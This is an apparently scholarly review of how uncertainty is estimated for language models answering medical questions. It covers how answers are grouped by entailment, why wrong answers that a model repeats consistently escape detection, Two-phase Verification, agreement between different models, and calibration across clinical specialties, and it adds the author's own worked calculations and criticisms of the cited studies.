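Pugaliya, Saxena and colleagues (2019), in *Pentagon at MEDIQA 2019*, tried to resolve synonyms and abbreviations before passing the text to the entailment model. Their system was an entry in MEDIQA 2019, a contest for systems that process medical language. It replaced terms with the names preferred in the UMLS, so "heart attack" became "myocardial infarction". It also expanded abbreviations using a list from Wikipedia, which the team edited by hand because it listed "is" and "be" as abbreviations. This approach would fix the first constructed case if the list expanded "MI" correctly. It is less reliable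 for an abbreviation such as "MS", whose meaning depends on context.

Their system labelled 85.7% of the contest's test pairs correctly and came seventh of 17. Pugaliya and colleagues found that it relied on word overlap and tended to choose "neutral" when the premise and hypothesis had few words in common. In one error, it chose "neutral" when the official label was "entailment". The premise said that a patient had started azithromycin, Solu-Medrol, albuterol and ipratropium, and the hypothesis was that "the patient is being treated for a chf exacerbation".

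The premise doesn't name a disease, so the inference depends on knowing what the drugs are for. The combination listed, an antibiotic, a steroid and two drugs that open the airways, is a standard treatment for a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), but "chf" in the hypothesis normally means congestive heart failure. If the hypothesis is printed correctly, "neutral" seems a better answer than the official one.

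Implied facts like this matter less for grouping than synonyms do. A patient's drugs may imply a disease, but the disease doesn't imply those particular drugs, so the two-way test should keep the statements apart anyway. Longer answers are harder to group when they describe the same plan in different ways, for example when one names the drugs and another gives their purpose.

The system also associated negation with contradiction. One premise described a patient who received Narcan, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids, without any significant change in mental status. The hypothesis was "the patient did not have an opioid overdose". The system labelled this a contradiction, but the correct label was neutral. Pugaliya and colleagues explain that most contradictory hypotheses in the training data contained words such as "not".

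Relying on word overlap can cause false merges as well as false splits. The researchers built a companion model to decide whether an answer to one medical question would also answer another. It tended to accept pairs of questions that shared medical terms, even when the questions were about different aspects of those terms. They suggest hiding medical terms at random during training, so that a model has to use the rest of the sentence. That might reduce its reliance on overlap, but it wouldn't teach a model that hypokalaemia and hyperkalaemia are opposites.

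### Shortcuts in the labels

A good score on MedNLI doesn't guarantee that a model compares the two sentences properly. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises they are meant to be judged against. It still labelled 62.6% of the test pairs correctly, only 11 points below InferSent, which had both sentences.

The classifier could do this because the doctors tended to write each type of hypothesis in a similar way. To contradict a note about a very ill patient, they often wrote that something was normal or that the patient had no history of a disease. Of the pairs that fitted this pattern, 83.8% were contradictions. Neutral hypotheses often mentioned common conditions and behaviours, such as obesity and smoking. Entailed hypotheses often replaced a specific term with a general one, such as "clindamycin"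 with "antibiotic".

SNLI has the same problem. Romanov and Shivade report that a classifier of this type scored 67.0 on SNLI, 53.9 on MultiNLI and 61.9 on MedNLI. Employing doctors instead of crowdworkers added medical knowledge but did not remove the shortcuts. Herlihy and Rudinger used an automatic filter to separate easy pairs from hard ones, and their classifier's accuracy fell to 40% on the hard test pairs.

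These shortcuts are a particular concern when grouping answers, because a rule based on one sentence can't establish whether two sentences agree. An entailment model that had learned to associate "normal" with contradiction might put "normal potassium" and "potassium within the reference range" in separate groups for no medical reason.

The habit of generalising causes another difficulty because it produces one-way entailments. "Clindamycin" entails "antibiotic" but not the reverse, while synonyms entail each other. If most of MedNLI's entailments run in one direction, as the instructions encouraged, a model trained on it learns from few examples of the equivalences that grouping depends on. MedNLI's premises also average 20 tokens and its hypotheses fewer than 6, whereas ten sampled answers to one question are usually more alike in length.

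### Matching the names of diseases

Some recent medical systems still group answers with general-purpose entailment models. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives "STEMI" and "ST-elevation myocardial infarction" as an example of two names for the same diagnosis. Its software puts each diagnosis into the sentence "The diagnosis is ..." and gives the sentences to a small version of DeBERTa. It merges two diagnoses if the probability of entailment is at least 0.7 in both directions.

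Srivastava and colleagues sampled five answers for each of 150 simulated patients. The average entropy was 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above the 0.5 at which the system flags a case as uncertain. The formula could produce high values even if the software missed no synonyms. Each answer lists several diagnoses, and the software divides the entropy by its maximum for the number of groups it found. If all five answers listed the same three diagnoses, there would be three groups of five and the score would be 1, the highest possible. Srivastava and colleagues don't report how accurate the grouping was, so how much missed synonyms contributed is unknown.

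An alternative is to compare disease names with a text encoder, which turns each name into a list of numbers. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models abandon a diagnosis when a patient insists on a different one. To detect a change of diagnosis, the study used CODER, an encoder trained on synonyms from the UMLS, and treated two names as the same disease if the distance between their encodings was below 0.15.

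The researchers also measured how close the wrong options in two sets of diagnostic questions were to the right answers. In 12.5% of cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, at least one wrong option fell within 0.15 of the right answer. The figure was 26.4% for DiagnosisArena, a set of more difficult case reports. A system that grouped answers within this distance would therefore count a wrong diagnosis as right in up to about a quarter of the harder cases, if the model gave that diagnosis.

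For some measurements, they first tried to link each name to a UMLS entry and used CODER only when this failed. Looking names up seems best for short answers. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share an entry, while hypokalaemia and hyperkalaemia have separate ones, so correct links would solve both constructed cases. A lookup is less useful when the answer is a full sentence about treatment or disease mechanisms.

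### Using a language model as the judge

Large language models are trained on a lot of medical text, and a current one will almost certainly recognise that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same. Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5 to a small entailment model for sentence-length answers. Using a large language model to judge entailment is also attractive for medicine because it needs no labelled clinical pairs and can take the question into account.

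Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, provide some evidence of how well it works. They asked AI systems to answer medical questions from published research and compared the answers with the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which are respected summaries of medical evidence. GPT-5.4 mini judged, among other things, whether an AI-written conclusion supported each claim in the Cochrane conclusion.

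Two doctors did the same task for 119 claims. They agreed with each other on 83.2%, and the judge agreed with each doctor on 85.4% on average. For a harder task, checking 129 AI-written claims against the full reviews, the figures were 69.1% and 69.5%. The judge therefore agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other, though on the first task it still disagreed with a doctor on about one claim in seven. The test covered only whether a claim was supported, which is a one-way relation, so it doesn't show how often such a judge would group answers wrongly.

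Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, studied whether mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion changes a model's accuracy and confidence. In one experiment, they removed the options from multiple-choice exam questions, sampled free-form answers and had GPT-5 mini group them by clinical meaning. They told it to ignore differences in wording and level of detail, and to group answers with the same diagnosis, mechanism, treatment plan, drug or class of drug.

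The prompt's rule about drugs is ambiguous. Metoprolol and atenolol are both beta-blockers, so the instruction to group answers with the same class of drug would put them together, but the instruction to separate answers that recommend different drugs would split them. The choice could matter for a patient who can take one but not the other.

*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* groups different readings of an unclear statement in a medical conversation. Its 2026 prompt tells the model to separate statements that differ in severity or type of pain, so "chest pain" and "severe chest pain" would probably be in different groups. A prompt that ignores the level of detail could put them together. Entropies computed with the two prompts wouldn't be comparable.

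Testoni and Calixto argue that there is often no single correct grouping, and that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable one. This is fair for differences in detail, but not for opposites such as hypokalaemia and hyperkalaemia. They inspected 50 groups by hand to confirm that the answers within each were similar, but they don't give an error rate. This kind of check can find false merges but not false splits, because it doesn't compare answers in different groups.

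Grouping errors could also affect how the study marked answers. The software chose one answer from each group at random, had GPT-5 mini mark it, and gave every other answer in the group the same mark. If a group contained five answers of "hypokalaemia" and five of "hyperkalaemia", all ten would be marked right or all ten marked wrong, depending on which answer was chosen. In a separate check, an intensive care doctor agreed with 89% of GPT-5 mini's marks, but that check tested the marking of individual answers, not the grouping.

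### How often does grouping fail on medical answers?

No study appears to have directly measured how accurately entailment models recognise when two clinical phrases mean the same. *MedHallu* (2025) groups medical answers by two-way entailment and prints some of the groups, but these examples don't show how often the method is wrong. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) uses clinical entailment models for a related purpose, to check that a reworded description of a patient keeps its meaning. Kuhn and colleagues measured their entailment model's accuracy on general questions.

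A direct test would be fairly simple. Doctors could group several answers to each of a few hundred medical questions by meaning. Researchers could then compare these groups with the software's, and recompute the AUROC using the doctors' groups to see how much the software's errors affect it.

The test should report false splits and false merges separately, and should count pairs of terms as well as pairs of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs. In the potassium example, a single error about two words misclassifies 25 of those pairs. In the heart attack example, missing all the synonyms misclassifies 31. An average over pairs of answers could therefore depend heavily on a few common terms.

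Testoni and Calixto's results show why such a test would be useful. Software can group answers to multiple-choice questions by letter, without judging their meaning. GPT-5.1 got 89% of these questions right, and its average confidence, calculated from semantic entropy, was 93%. Without the options, its accuracy fell to 69% but its confidence only to 90%. False merges could explain some of this overconfidence, as could wrong diagnoses that the model repeats every time.

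## Two-phase Verification: medical answers that are wrong but consistent

A model that repeats the same wrong diagnosis on every run would look confident even if software grouped its answers perfectly. Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024) argued in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering* that this problem is common in medicine. They found that standard uncertainty measures did little better than chance on medical questions, and proposed Two-phase Verification, which tests the model's explanation for its answer.

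They tested Llama 2 Chat, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on three question sets. PubMedQA supplies a passage from a research abstract and asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe". MedQA and MedMCQA are the exam sets also used to test Word-Sequence Entropy, but here the models chose from the answer options. They computed the entropy scores from five answers per question, sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three sets.

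| Method | 7B model | 13B model | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between answers (ROUGE-L) | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.492 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.538 | 0.528 | 0.533 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.551 | 0.513 | 0.532 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.576 | 0.517 | 0.546 |
| Asking whether each step is true | 0.521 | 0.530 | 0.526 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 0.575 | 0.560 | 0.567 |
| Two-phase Verification | 0.566 | 0.605 | 0.586 |

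### Why a repeated error looks certain

Wu and colleagues suggest that professional medical knowledge is scarce in the text used to train general models. A model may therefore learn one false answer and little that contradicts it, and then give that answer confidently every time.

If a model names the same wrong disease in all ten answers, the semantic entropy is zero, as it was when every answer about sotorasib named G12D. Predictive entropy is also low if the wording is predictable. If each of the ten identical answers has a probability of 0.95, the estimate is 0.05 nats.

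Repeated errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose a model never varies its answer when it is right, and also repeats itself on 80 of the 100 questions it gets wrong. Ranked by uncertainty, the 20 wrong answers that vary are above every right one. The other 80 tie with the right answers, and AUROC counts a tie as half. The AUROC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

### From correcting answers to scoring them

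Two-phase Verification adapts a method that *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced for correcting answers. The model drafts a reply, writes questions that test its facts, answers those questions and then revises the draft. In the paper's example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but answered "Chicago" when asked where she was born.

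Llama 65B got about 17% of the names in such lists right, but answered about 70% of the separate verification questions correctly. Verification raised the share of correct names to 29% when the model could see its draft while answering, and to 36% when the draft was hidden, because a model that can see its earlier mistake tends to repeat it. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, perhaps because models tend to agree with a claim stated in the question.

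The method can only draw on what the model learned in training. In a test on biographies, it did worse on very rare facts than a commercial system that looked up information. If medical errors come from missing knowledge, this limit should apply to them too.

Wu and colleagues turned the idea into an uncertainty score:

1. The model answers the medical question and explains its answer step by step.
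2. It writes a verification question for each step.
3. It answers each verification question without seeing the explanation.
4. It answers the same question again, this time with the relevant step in view.
5. An entailment model compares the two answers, using the same two-way test as semantic entropy.

The uncertainty score is the number of inconsistent steps divided by the total number of steps in the explanation, so two inconsistent steps out of five give a score of 0.4.

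One of the paper's examples concerns ringed sideroblasts, immature red blood cells with iron deposits around the nucleus. A step in the model's explanation calls them "a characteristic feature of iron overload", and the verification question is "What condition are ringed sideroblasts typically indicative of?" Doctors associate these cells mainly with sideroblastic anaemia and some bone marrow disorders. The step fails if the model answers "sideroblastic anaemia" without the statement in its prompt and "iron overload" with it. But if the model has firmly learned the wrong association, it may answer "iron overload" both times, and the step passes.

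The second answer usually restates the step, but it puts the claim in the same form as the independent answer, which makes the two easier to compare. In Wu and colleagues' version of Chain-of-Verification, the model compares its independent answer directly with the original statement. They found this unreliable, because "consistent" is ambiguous and the answer may include details that the statement omits.

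### Small gains on a weak model

Two-phase Verification had the highest overall average, but only by 0.019 over Chain-of-Verification and 0.040 over length-normalised entropy. It came first in three of the six combinations of model and question set. With the 7B model, both of those methods had slightly higher averages than Two-phase Verification. Wu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the ranking of the top methods is uncertain. The best result was on MedQA with the 13B model, where Two-phase Verification scored 0.646 and semantic entropy 0.490.

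A more basic problem is that the 7B model answered only 30% of MedQA questions correctly, while guessing among four options would get 25%. If the model could answer some questions reliably and guessed at random on the rest, it would answer about 7% reliably and guess another 23% correctly, so more than three-quarters of its correct answers would be lucky. No uncertainty score can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Even a score that identified every reliable answer would have an AUROC of only about 0.61.

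This is a rough ceiling, since real models often have partial knowledge, but it makes the 0.555 for Two-phase Verification and 0.515 for semantic entropy on these questions look less poor. The low scores are also compatible with consistent errors but don't show that they were common, because a model that guessed differently on every run would have high entropy whether its guess was right or wrong, and the AUROC would again be near 0.5.

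*Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (Martinez, 2026) tested the method on a newer 7B model, Qwen2.5. Its version compared answers by word overlap and multiplied the model's stated confidence by the share of consistent answers. On 250 MedQA questions, the expected calibration error fell from 0.355 to 0.178, but AUROC also fell slightly, from 0.574 to 0.556. AUROC fell on three of the paper's four question sets.

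Most of the improvement in calibration probably came from lowering confidence overall. Average confidence on the 250 questions dropped from 0.90 to 0.42, while accuracy stayed at 54%. Martinez got better results by combining verification with votes from four copies of the model, each prompted to act as a different specialist. This raised AUROC to 0.630 but took about 16 times as many model calls as one unverified answer. He mainly selected questions on which the four copies disagreed, which would have excluded many of the consistent errors the method was meant to catch. He also acknowledges that a wrong answer with a consistent explanation still gets a high confidence score.

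A later variant, *Do I Really Know?* (2026), trains a model to question its own answer, answer the original question again and abstain if the two answers conflict. It deals with general factual questions. Like Two-phase Verification, it would miss an error that the model repeats in its second answer.

### Missing knowledge or unfamiliar words?

Vocabulary could also have contributed to the poor results. Wu and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a general-purpose entailment model, to compare answers, and don't report how accurate it was on medical terms. A missed synonym would make a sound step count as inconsistent, and treating opposite terms as equivalent would hide a contradiction.

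When a model answers multiple-choice questions by letter, there are no phrases to match, so synonyms can't explain a poor result. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence of Qwen2.5-32B by the gap between the probabilities of its two leading options. This measure had an AUROC of 0.781 on MedQA but 0.506 on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions with ten options each. Agreement among five samples, tested on 200 of the specialist questions, did little better, at 0.522.

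Accuracy fell too, from 72% on MedQA to 15% on MedXpertQA, where guessing would get 10%. The earlier calculation gives a maximum AUROC of about 0.68 for the specialist questions, so lucky guesses explain only part of the drop in AUROC. Adding retrieved medical text to the prompt raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points on MedXpertQA but only 2.4 on MedQA, which suggests that the model lacked information it needed for the harder set. This doesn't entirely rule out vocabulary as a cause, because the model could still have misunderstood a rare term in the question.

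Greater knowledge doesn't necessarily bring a better uncertainty signal. She and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model from 2026, which got 41% of a 200-question MedXpertQA sample right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.41, so its confidence tended to be higher when its answer was wrong.

Consistent errors also occur on questions with ordinary vocabulary. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. It counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

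Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The low scores follow largely from how self-consistent errors are defined. These errors also persist in larger models, which is more informative. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be partly responsible, whereas Wu and colleagues blame too little good information.

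### When all eight answers agree

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of consistent errors in medicine. Wang, Wang and Yang sampled eight answers to each question from Qwen3-8B, in a system that retrieves medical text and tries again if the answers disagree. The table shows how often all eight answers agreed at the first attempt and, when they did, how often they were wrong.

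| Question set | All eight agreed | Wrong when all agreed |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

Agreement is still useful on the easier sets, where unanimous answers were right much more often than wrong. On MedQA, first-round agreement had an AUROC of 0.677 over all questions. But it can't identify the 100 wrong answers among the 746 unanimous ones, because all 746 have the same score.

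Wang, Wang and Yang's abstention method, ProbeGuard, uses two further signals for these questions. One measures whether the eight explanations reach compatible conclusions. An entailment model scores each pair of concluding claims in both directions, and the software averages the lower score from each pair. This signal had an AUROC of 0.587 on the unanimous MedQA answers. The entailment model is again a general-purpose DeBERTa, so missed medical synonyms may have weakened the signal.

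The other signal tests whether the model keeps its answer when given opposing evidence. The model writes search queries intended to challenge its answer, the system retrieves up to eight documents, and the model answers eight more times using those documents. The score is the share of new answers that keep the original choice. Its AUROC was 0.642, and combining the two signals raised this to 0.685.

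In one case, a patient developed pneumonia after a week in hospital with a stroke. All eight answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. The search queries drew attention to hospital-acquired infections, and all eight new answers correctly named *Staphylococcus aureus*. The model seems to have relied on a familiar association despite the week in hospital. Thin training data is an unlikely explanation for the mistake.

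Such corrections were uncommon. The majority answer changed on 14.0% of the wrong MedQA questions and 4.2% of the right ones. Because there were many more right answers, this amounts to about 14 wrong answers and 27 right ones. A system that always adopted the new answer would therefore do more harm than good, although a change is still a reason to abstain. The content of the documents mattered, since no majority answer changed when the researchers told the model to reconsider without documents, and irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong majority answers.

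ProbeGuard then tests a series of thresholds on questions with known answers and picks the one that releases the most answers while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit with 95% confidence. With a limit of 15%, it released 55% of the unanimous MedQA answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong. If these rates held for all 746 questions, ProbeGuard would withhold about 63 of the 100 wrong answers, along with about 270 right ones. With more labelled questions to set the threshold, it could release 89% under the same limit. With a stricter limit of 10%, it released 22%, and 6.5% of those were wrong.

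The unanimous answers already had an error rate of 13.4%, so the 15% limit was fairly easy to meet. The guarantee also depends on future questions resembling the ones used to set the threshold, and it applies to the whole set rather than to each specialty. In emergency medicine, 19.1% of the released answers were wrong. The test adds a median of 114 seconds per unanimous question, compared with 72 seconds to generate the original answers.

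### Agreement between different models

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors made by Qwen2.5-14B. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a way to use this difference without generating a second answer. The method measures the perplexity of the first model's answer under a second model and treats a high value as a sign of error.

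Models' errors are far from independent, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. In one extreme case, models from Google and Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Tan and colleagues used a stricter test, counting an overlap only if the second model also repeated the error consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) likewise found that confident errors on difficult science and mathematics questions recurred across providers more often than chance would predict.

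Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, compared three copies of Qwen3-32B with three different models on 2,000 Vietnamese medical questions. The copies all gave the same wrong answer for 14.6% of the questions, and the different models did so for 5.4%. The different models agreed less often, but their unanimous answers were more accurate, at 86.3% compared with 79.8% for the copies.

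Letting the models confer removed most of this advantage. After each model read a summary of all three analyses and voted again, the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer rose from 5.4% to 20.9%, and the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.68 to 0.57. In tests with three copies of one model, a copy that alone had the right answer switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases, depending on the model and question set. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues therefore recommend using the votes cast before any discussion to decide which questions a clinician should review.

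## Mind the Gap: uncertainty across eleven clinical specialties

Agreement among repeated answers looked nearly useless in Wu and colleagues' tests of small Llama 2 models, but later work with larger models was more encouraging. Savage and colleagues (2025) found that agreement could identify wrong diagnoses fairly well. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) extends their test to more models, more kinds of question and eleven specialties.

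### Agreement among free-text answers

Savage and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B questions about diagnosis and treatment. They used 418 exam questions with the answer options removed, 200 published case reports and 105 scenarios of their own. Doctors marked the answers.

*Mind the Gap* sampled 15 answers to each question and measured their agreement in two ways. GPT-4 identified the most common answer and counted how many of the 15 matched it, and a text encoder scored how similar the answers were.

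Each model's best agreement score had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.79 for diagnosis and between 0.56 and 0.75 for treatment. Savage and colleagues suggest that treatment is harder because several options may be partly right even though only one counts as best.

The encoder ranked answers slightly better than GPT-4's count did, but nearly all its similarities fell between 0.8 and 1, so they were poor estimates of accuracy. A hospital with enough marked cases could rescale them, but otherwise the count is the better choice. The confidence that models stated in words was almost always too high.

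### Grouping answers by option letter

Testoni and Calixto used 1,810 four-option exam questions. Six common specialties had 145 questions each: gastroenterology, cardiology, obstetrics and gynaecology, neurology, infectious diseases and paediatrics. The other 940 questions covered biomedical engineering, clinical laboratory science, clinical psychology, occupational therapy and speech-language pathology. Llama 3.1 70B sorted the questions into six types: diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic test, definition, procedure and other.

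The researchers tested ten open models. Six were general-purpose, two had extra training on biomedical text, and two wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The researchers also ran a shorter test on three OpenAI models.

To measure semantic entropy, the researchers sampled ten answers per question and shuffled the options each time, so a model that always picked the first option would look uncertain. They asked the model to start each answer with the letter of its chosen option, and the software grouped the answers by the option chosen.

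This detail largely explains why their results are stronger than some reported elsewhere. In the Word-Sequence Entropy tests, where semantic entropy scored 0.54 on MedQA, an entailment model had to decide whether free-text answers meant the same thing. Here, comparing option letters didn't require recognising that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are synonyms. Newer models probably helped too. Option letters don't guarantee a good score, though, since agreement among them was close to useless on the specialist questions in MedXpertQA.

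Semantic entropy did best overall. When the researchers repeated the test at a temperature of 1, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.90 for eight of the ten models, and 0.67 and 0.71 for the other two, both older Mistral models.

### Why the single-pass scores did poorly

The average token probability and G-NLL, Aichberger and colleagues' score for a single greedy answer, did much worse. G-NLL had matched or beaten semantic entropy on general questions. Answer length seems to explain its poor result here better than the medical subject matter does. Aichberger and colleagues found G-NLL strongest on short phrases, which contain little besides the fact in question, whereas Testoni and Calixto computed it over the whole written answer.

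Suppose a model gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.55 and then writes 40 tokens of explanation, each with a probability of 0.9. The letter contributes 0.60 nats to the score and the explanation contributes 4.2. Six more tokens of explanation would add 0.63 nats, more than the model's uncertainty about the answer contributes.

Scoring only the answer letter works much better. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.87 with this method for nine models on 2,522 MedQA questions. Testoni and Calixto's later study, *Calibrated?*, also tests the letter's probability on MedQA questions. The table compares its AUROC with that of semantic entropy.

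| Model | Letter probability, one answer | Semantic entropy, ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Sampling ten answers helped three of the models considerably but didn't help Llama 3.1 70B. So the poor results in *Mind the Gap* are evidence against averaging or summing probabilities over a long answer, not against single-pass scores in general.

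### Differences between specialties

Every open model got between 27% and 35% of the speech-language pathology questions right, when guessing would get 25%. GPT-4.1 got 31%, compared with 88% to 94% in each of the other ten specialties. I suspect the questions or the answer key more than the models' knowledge. Testoni and Calixto note that the question set's creators found the same pattern, but don't investigate the cause. If the key is unreliable, no uncertainty score can do well on these questions, and GPT-4.1's AUROC was indeed 0.50.

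The calibration figure for GPT-4.1 in this specialty also looks wrong. Testoni and Calixto report 0.016 as the average of its calibration error and Brier score. But if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 31% of answers are right, the Brier score is at least 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.21, so the average must be above 0.10.

Differences among the common specialties are harder to interpret because the samples are small. GPT-4.1's semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology, but the model got only about 15 questions wrong in each. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the lower figure is 0.06 to 0.08, so the gap could be mostly chance.

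Calibration varies by specialty in newer models too. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for their confidence on 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. The average calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were also least accurate.

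That threefold difference may reflect harder questions in preventive medicine rather than models being worse at estimating their confidence there, because Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty. A model whose stated confidence is about the same in every specialty will have a larger calibration error where its accuracy is lower. Either way, a clinic that chooses a confidence threshold using dermatology questions may accept too many wrong answers in another specialty.

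### Definitions and procedures

Definition questions were among the easiest for nearly every model, perhaps because they resemble encyclopedia entries in the training text. Procedure questions were generally the hardest. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 85% of definition questions correctly and 63% of procedure questions. Testoni and Calixto found that uncertainty scores tended to separate right answers from wrong ones less well on the harder question types.

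The result for procedures may have more to do with speech-language pathology than with procedures. The question-type breakdown of a later test on the six common specialties has no procedure category, so most procedure questions probably come from the five less common ones. DeepSeek got 31% right in speech-language pathology and about 89% across the other four. If a little under half of the procedure questions came from speech-language pathology, that alone would account for DeepSeek's 63% on procedures. A breakdown by question type within each specialty would settle this.

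### Small models and biomedical models

The most surprising result in *Mind the Gap* is that the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the best discrimination overall, significantly better than the runner-up, although it was one of the least accurate and worst calibrated. In obstetrics and gynaecology, it got only 51% of questions right but had the highest AUROC.

This may be because larger models make fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, as Tan and colleagues found. If so, the small model's errors are easier to detect mainly because it makes many more varying ones. A high AUROC therefore doesn't make the small model a safer choice.

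The small model's lead also disappeared under other conditions. The table shows semantic entropy results from the repeat of *Mind the Gap* at a temperature of 1 and from Testoni and Calixto's *Calibrated?*, which used 2,364 MedQA questions.

| Model | *Mind the Gap*: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | *Calibrated?*: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.87 | 0.10 | 56% | 0.77 | 0.21 |
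| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.81 | 0.05 | 58% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 67% | 0.78 | 0.03 | 64% | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 0.87 | 0.04 | 84% | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 70% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 77% | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 77% | 0.90 | 0.12 | not tested | | |

DeepSeek had both the highest AUROC and the largest calibration error in the first test. OpenBioLLM had the highest AUROC in the second.

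Extra biomedical training did not consistently improve results. The 8-billion-parameter biomedical model was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B in both tests, but its AUROC was lower. Among the larger models, the general Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than OpenBioLLM in both tests and in five of the six common specialties at the original temperature. OpenBioLLM was the only model to exceed 70% accuracy on procedure questions, but its uncertainty scores on those questions were the least reliable of the models compared.

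*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) reports a similar problem for questions about medical images, where the two biomedical models were the worst calibrated overall. The option label's probability usually ranked answers best, but it was among the worst-calibrated scores for the biomedical MedGemma models.

Some of the calibration results depend on how researchers convert entropy into confidence. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto divide the entropy by its maximum for four options, 1.39 nats, and subtract the result from 1. If a model chooses B seven times, C twice and D once, the entropy is 0.80 and the confidence is 0.42. If it splits five to five between B and C, the entropy is 0.69 and the confidence is 0.50. The even split gets the higher confidence, although B has fewer votes. Using the most common answer's share of the votes as the confidence would avoid this.

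### Counting "Wait" in reasoning traces

Sampling ten answers is slow, especially for models that reason at length, so Testoni and Calixto looked for signs of uncertainty in a single written chain of reasoning, or trace.

One example in "Mind the Gap" is a question about what else a doctor would be likely to find in a tall, flexible 28-year-old with tearing chest pain. DeepSeek identified a tear in the aorta, then wrote "Wait" several times while comparing heart murmurs that might fit. It chose the murmur of an abnormal aortic valve. That answer is probably wrong, because the patient's build suggests Marfan syndrome, which often causes the mitral valve to prolapse, and another option described the typical murmur of that condition.

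The method counts the tokens in the trace, the questions the model asks itself and the occurrences of "Wait". A regression then combines the three counts to predict whether the answer is right. For DeepSeek the fitted formula is

$$\text{confidence} = 0.83 - 0.093\,(\text{tokens}) - 0.020\,(\text{questions}) - 0.084\,(\text{waits})$$

where each count is on a normalised scale. If the units are standard deviations from the average, a trace one unit above average on all three counts gets a confidence of 0.63.

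The researchers fitted the formula on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. For both reasoning models, it beat the scores based on token probabilities and came close to semantic entropy, using one generated answer instead of ten. The comparison slightly favours the formula on calibration because, unlike semantic entropy, it was fitted to labelled data. But even a plain sum of the three counts, which needs no labels, beat the token-probability scores in most cases.

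More frequent use of the word "Wait" predicted a wrong answer from DeepSeek but a right answer from s1.1-32B, where the coefficient was +0.071 at a given length and number of questions. Length was the more dependable sign, with longer traces predicting errors in both models. On the less common specialties, the method still worked for DeepSeek but helped s1.1 only slightly. A hospital would need to refit the formula for each model, and probably after each update.

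### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a score. The set is larger when the model is less certain. The method chooses the cutoff for including an answer so that the set should contain the right answer a fixed share of the time, here 90%.

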